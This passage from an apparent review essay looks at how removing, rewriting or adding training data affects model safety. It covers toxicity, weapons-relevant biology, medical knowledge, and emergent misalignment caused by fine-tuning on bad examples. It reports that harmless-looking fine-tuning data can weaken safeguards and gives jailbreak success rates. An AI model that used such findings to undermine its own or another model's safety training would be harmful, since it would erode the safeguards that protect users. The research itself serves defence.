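Without steering, the model that had seen 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it could become much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) at a similar prediction error. On the other set of prompts, the clean model was slightly less toxic at that level of error (13.3 against 14.3), so the steering results alone are not very strong evidence for training on toxic data.

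Training on preference comparisons gave more convincing results. It lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only to 38.9, but the 4chan model's to 27.5. On the other prompts, the scores were 29.7 and 13.0. After fine-tuning on example answers, the two models scored much closer together on ToxiGen, at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan posts peaked when they made up about 10% of the data. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

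Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found in *Safety Pretraining* that removal by itself could backfire. They gave web text a harm score from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training even though the problems are harmless. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

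| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewritten versions keep the facts but explain the harm. One page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That is a reasonable explanation for the rise to 43.8%, but keeping only the safest text also removes much history and news, and losing that general knowledge could have contributed.

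The improvements in the last three rows come from adding text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that adding artificial documents to pretraining data improved models' behaviour, and that developers may not need to filter the rest of the data. A team that has found harmful documents could therefore consider rewriting some of them. Reviewers would then have to check the rewrites too, since these might add errors or leave the harmful part in.

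### Dangerous knowledge is different

Removal has worked much better when the aim was to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the models' knowledge with a public test that covers related but less dangerous material.

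The stronger filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to restore the knowledge, they still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

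The word list almost certainly removed many harmless documents. In a smaller, later stage of training, it flagged 9.36% of documents, and a classifier confirmed only about half of those flags. The models' general scores didn't noticeably suffer, so a developer may reasonably accept many false removals in a narrow subject like virology, since most users will never need virology papers. False removals are harder to accept when they affect everything written about sex or race.

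The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not a huge amount of fine-tuning, although collecting good text for it could be expensive.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether developers need to remove whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One method removed every document that a classifier labeled medical. Another hid only the medical words and phrases in each document.

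Hiding words worked far better than removing medical documents. An unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with words hidden, compared with about one 30th to match the largest model trained without medical documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Hiding words slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in other subjects.

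The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with hidden words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Human reviewers also usually keep or remove whole documents. Marking the harmful passage would take them longer, but software could then remove only that passage and keep the rest.

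Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on a filtered corpus and repeatedly adjusted them during training to make them worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Removal works for biology and medicine but not reliably for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce rude text, or comply with a harmful request, without precise knowledge, so removing examples doesn't take away the ability. A technical fact may appear in only a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily infer it. Rathi and Radford add a reason why safety training could also work differently for the two kinds of content. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that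 the words are unfamiliar. Insults mostly use words that also appear in harmless text, so the model has to distinguish how they are being used.

The explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly by removing toxic language and dangerous knowledge from the same corpus and comparing the models. They also used different model sizes, filters and tests. For now, it makes sense for a team to remove specialised dangerous knowledge thoroughly, and to test whether removing more toxic language helps the finished model. Some current filtering is less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic removal of personal data and of sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

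### Who decided what to remove?

In none of these experiments did people read the pretraining text and decide what to remove.

| Study | Text removed or added | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Removed toxic documents | A classifier trained on people's labels of online comments |
| Li and colleagues | Added 4chan posts | None; all 4chan text counted as toxic |
| Maini and colleagues | Removed or rewrote harmful text | Language models and a classifier |
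| O'Brien and colleagues | Removed biology documents | A word list written by a language model, and a classifier trained partly on experts' labels |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical words or documents | Classifiers trained on labels from language models |

Maini and colleagues write in one place that GPT-4 labelled their classifier's 10,000 training examples, and in another that experts did.

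The results therefore show what happens when software removes text, including its mistakes. More accurate human decisions might keep more useful text, but they might also remove more of the examples that seem to help with later safety training. Researchers could test this by training one model on a small corpus screened by people and another on the same corpus screened by a filter, then comparing the two models.

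Rathi and Radford's results suggest that misses matter more than false removals when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. Filters trained on poor labels worked less well, but the researchers could make up for much of this by lowering the cut-off to remove more text, provided they also trained the model for longer. A human team with the same aim could tell its reviewers to remove doubtful documents.

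### When every item looks acceptable

Reviewers judge items one at a time, but whether an example harms the model can depend on how many others like it are in the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied cases in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one subject makes a model behave badly in others. The researchers used 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misbehaviour in other subjects appeared only when the bad share reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%.

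This is encouraging for human review of small datasets. If 1,500 of the 6,000 examples were bad and reviewers found and removed 80% of them, 300 bad examples would remain among 4,800, or about 6%. That would probably be few enough to prevent the wider misbehaviour. However, review works only if people can recognise a bad example when they read it.

Fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety even when reviewers would find nothing harmful in it. *DataShield* (2026) examined fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Training on Alpaca severely weakened the safety of one model, Qwen2.5, but had no obvious effect on another, Llama 3. A reviewer could not have correctly labelled the examples as safe or unsafe without knowing which model would be trained on them. Automatic methods that removed the riskiest 20% of examples helped, but not always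 enough. In one case, a Llama 3 model trained on the filtered Dolly data still complied with 60% of harmful requests in a test, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning.

Models can also combine harmless material into something harmful, even if reviewers judge every item correctly. *No Safe Dose* (2026) removed all images flagged as unsafe from a dataset and trained image generators on the rest. The generators still produced unsafe images, at rates of 9.6% and 23.1% in two versions of the experiment. The paper attributes this to a model's ability to learn separate elements from safe images and put them together. Further training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate again.

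Training data can therefore pass a safety screening and still make a model less safe. Item-by-item review can support the claim that a dataset contains little of the content listed in the criteria, but not that a model trained on it will behave safely, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. To support that second claim, a team also has to examine the dataset as a whole and test a model trained on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to account for the whole dataset during screening. A model first predicts what kind of misbehaviour the full dataset might cause, and a classifier then judges each example using that prediction. Human reviewers could work in a similar way if they saw a summary of the dataset before they began.

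Tests of a trained model can also miss early signs of misbehaviour. In the experiment with 6,000 examples, the model passed every behavioural test when 5% of the examples were bad, but it already had a pattern of internal activity linked to misbehaviour.
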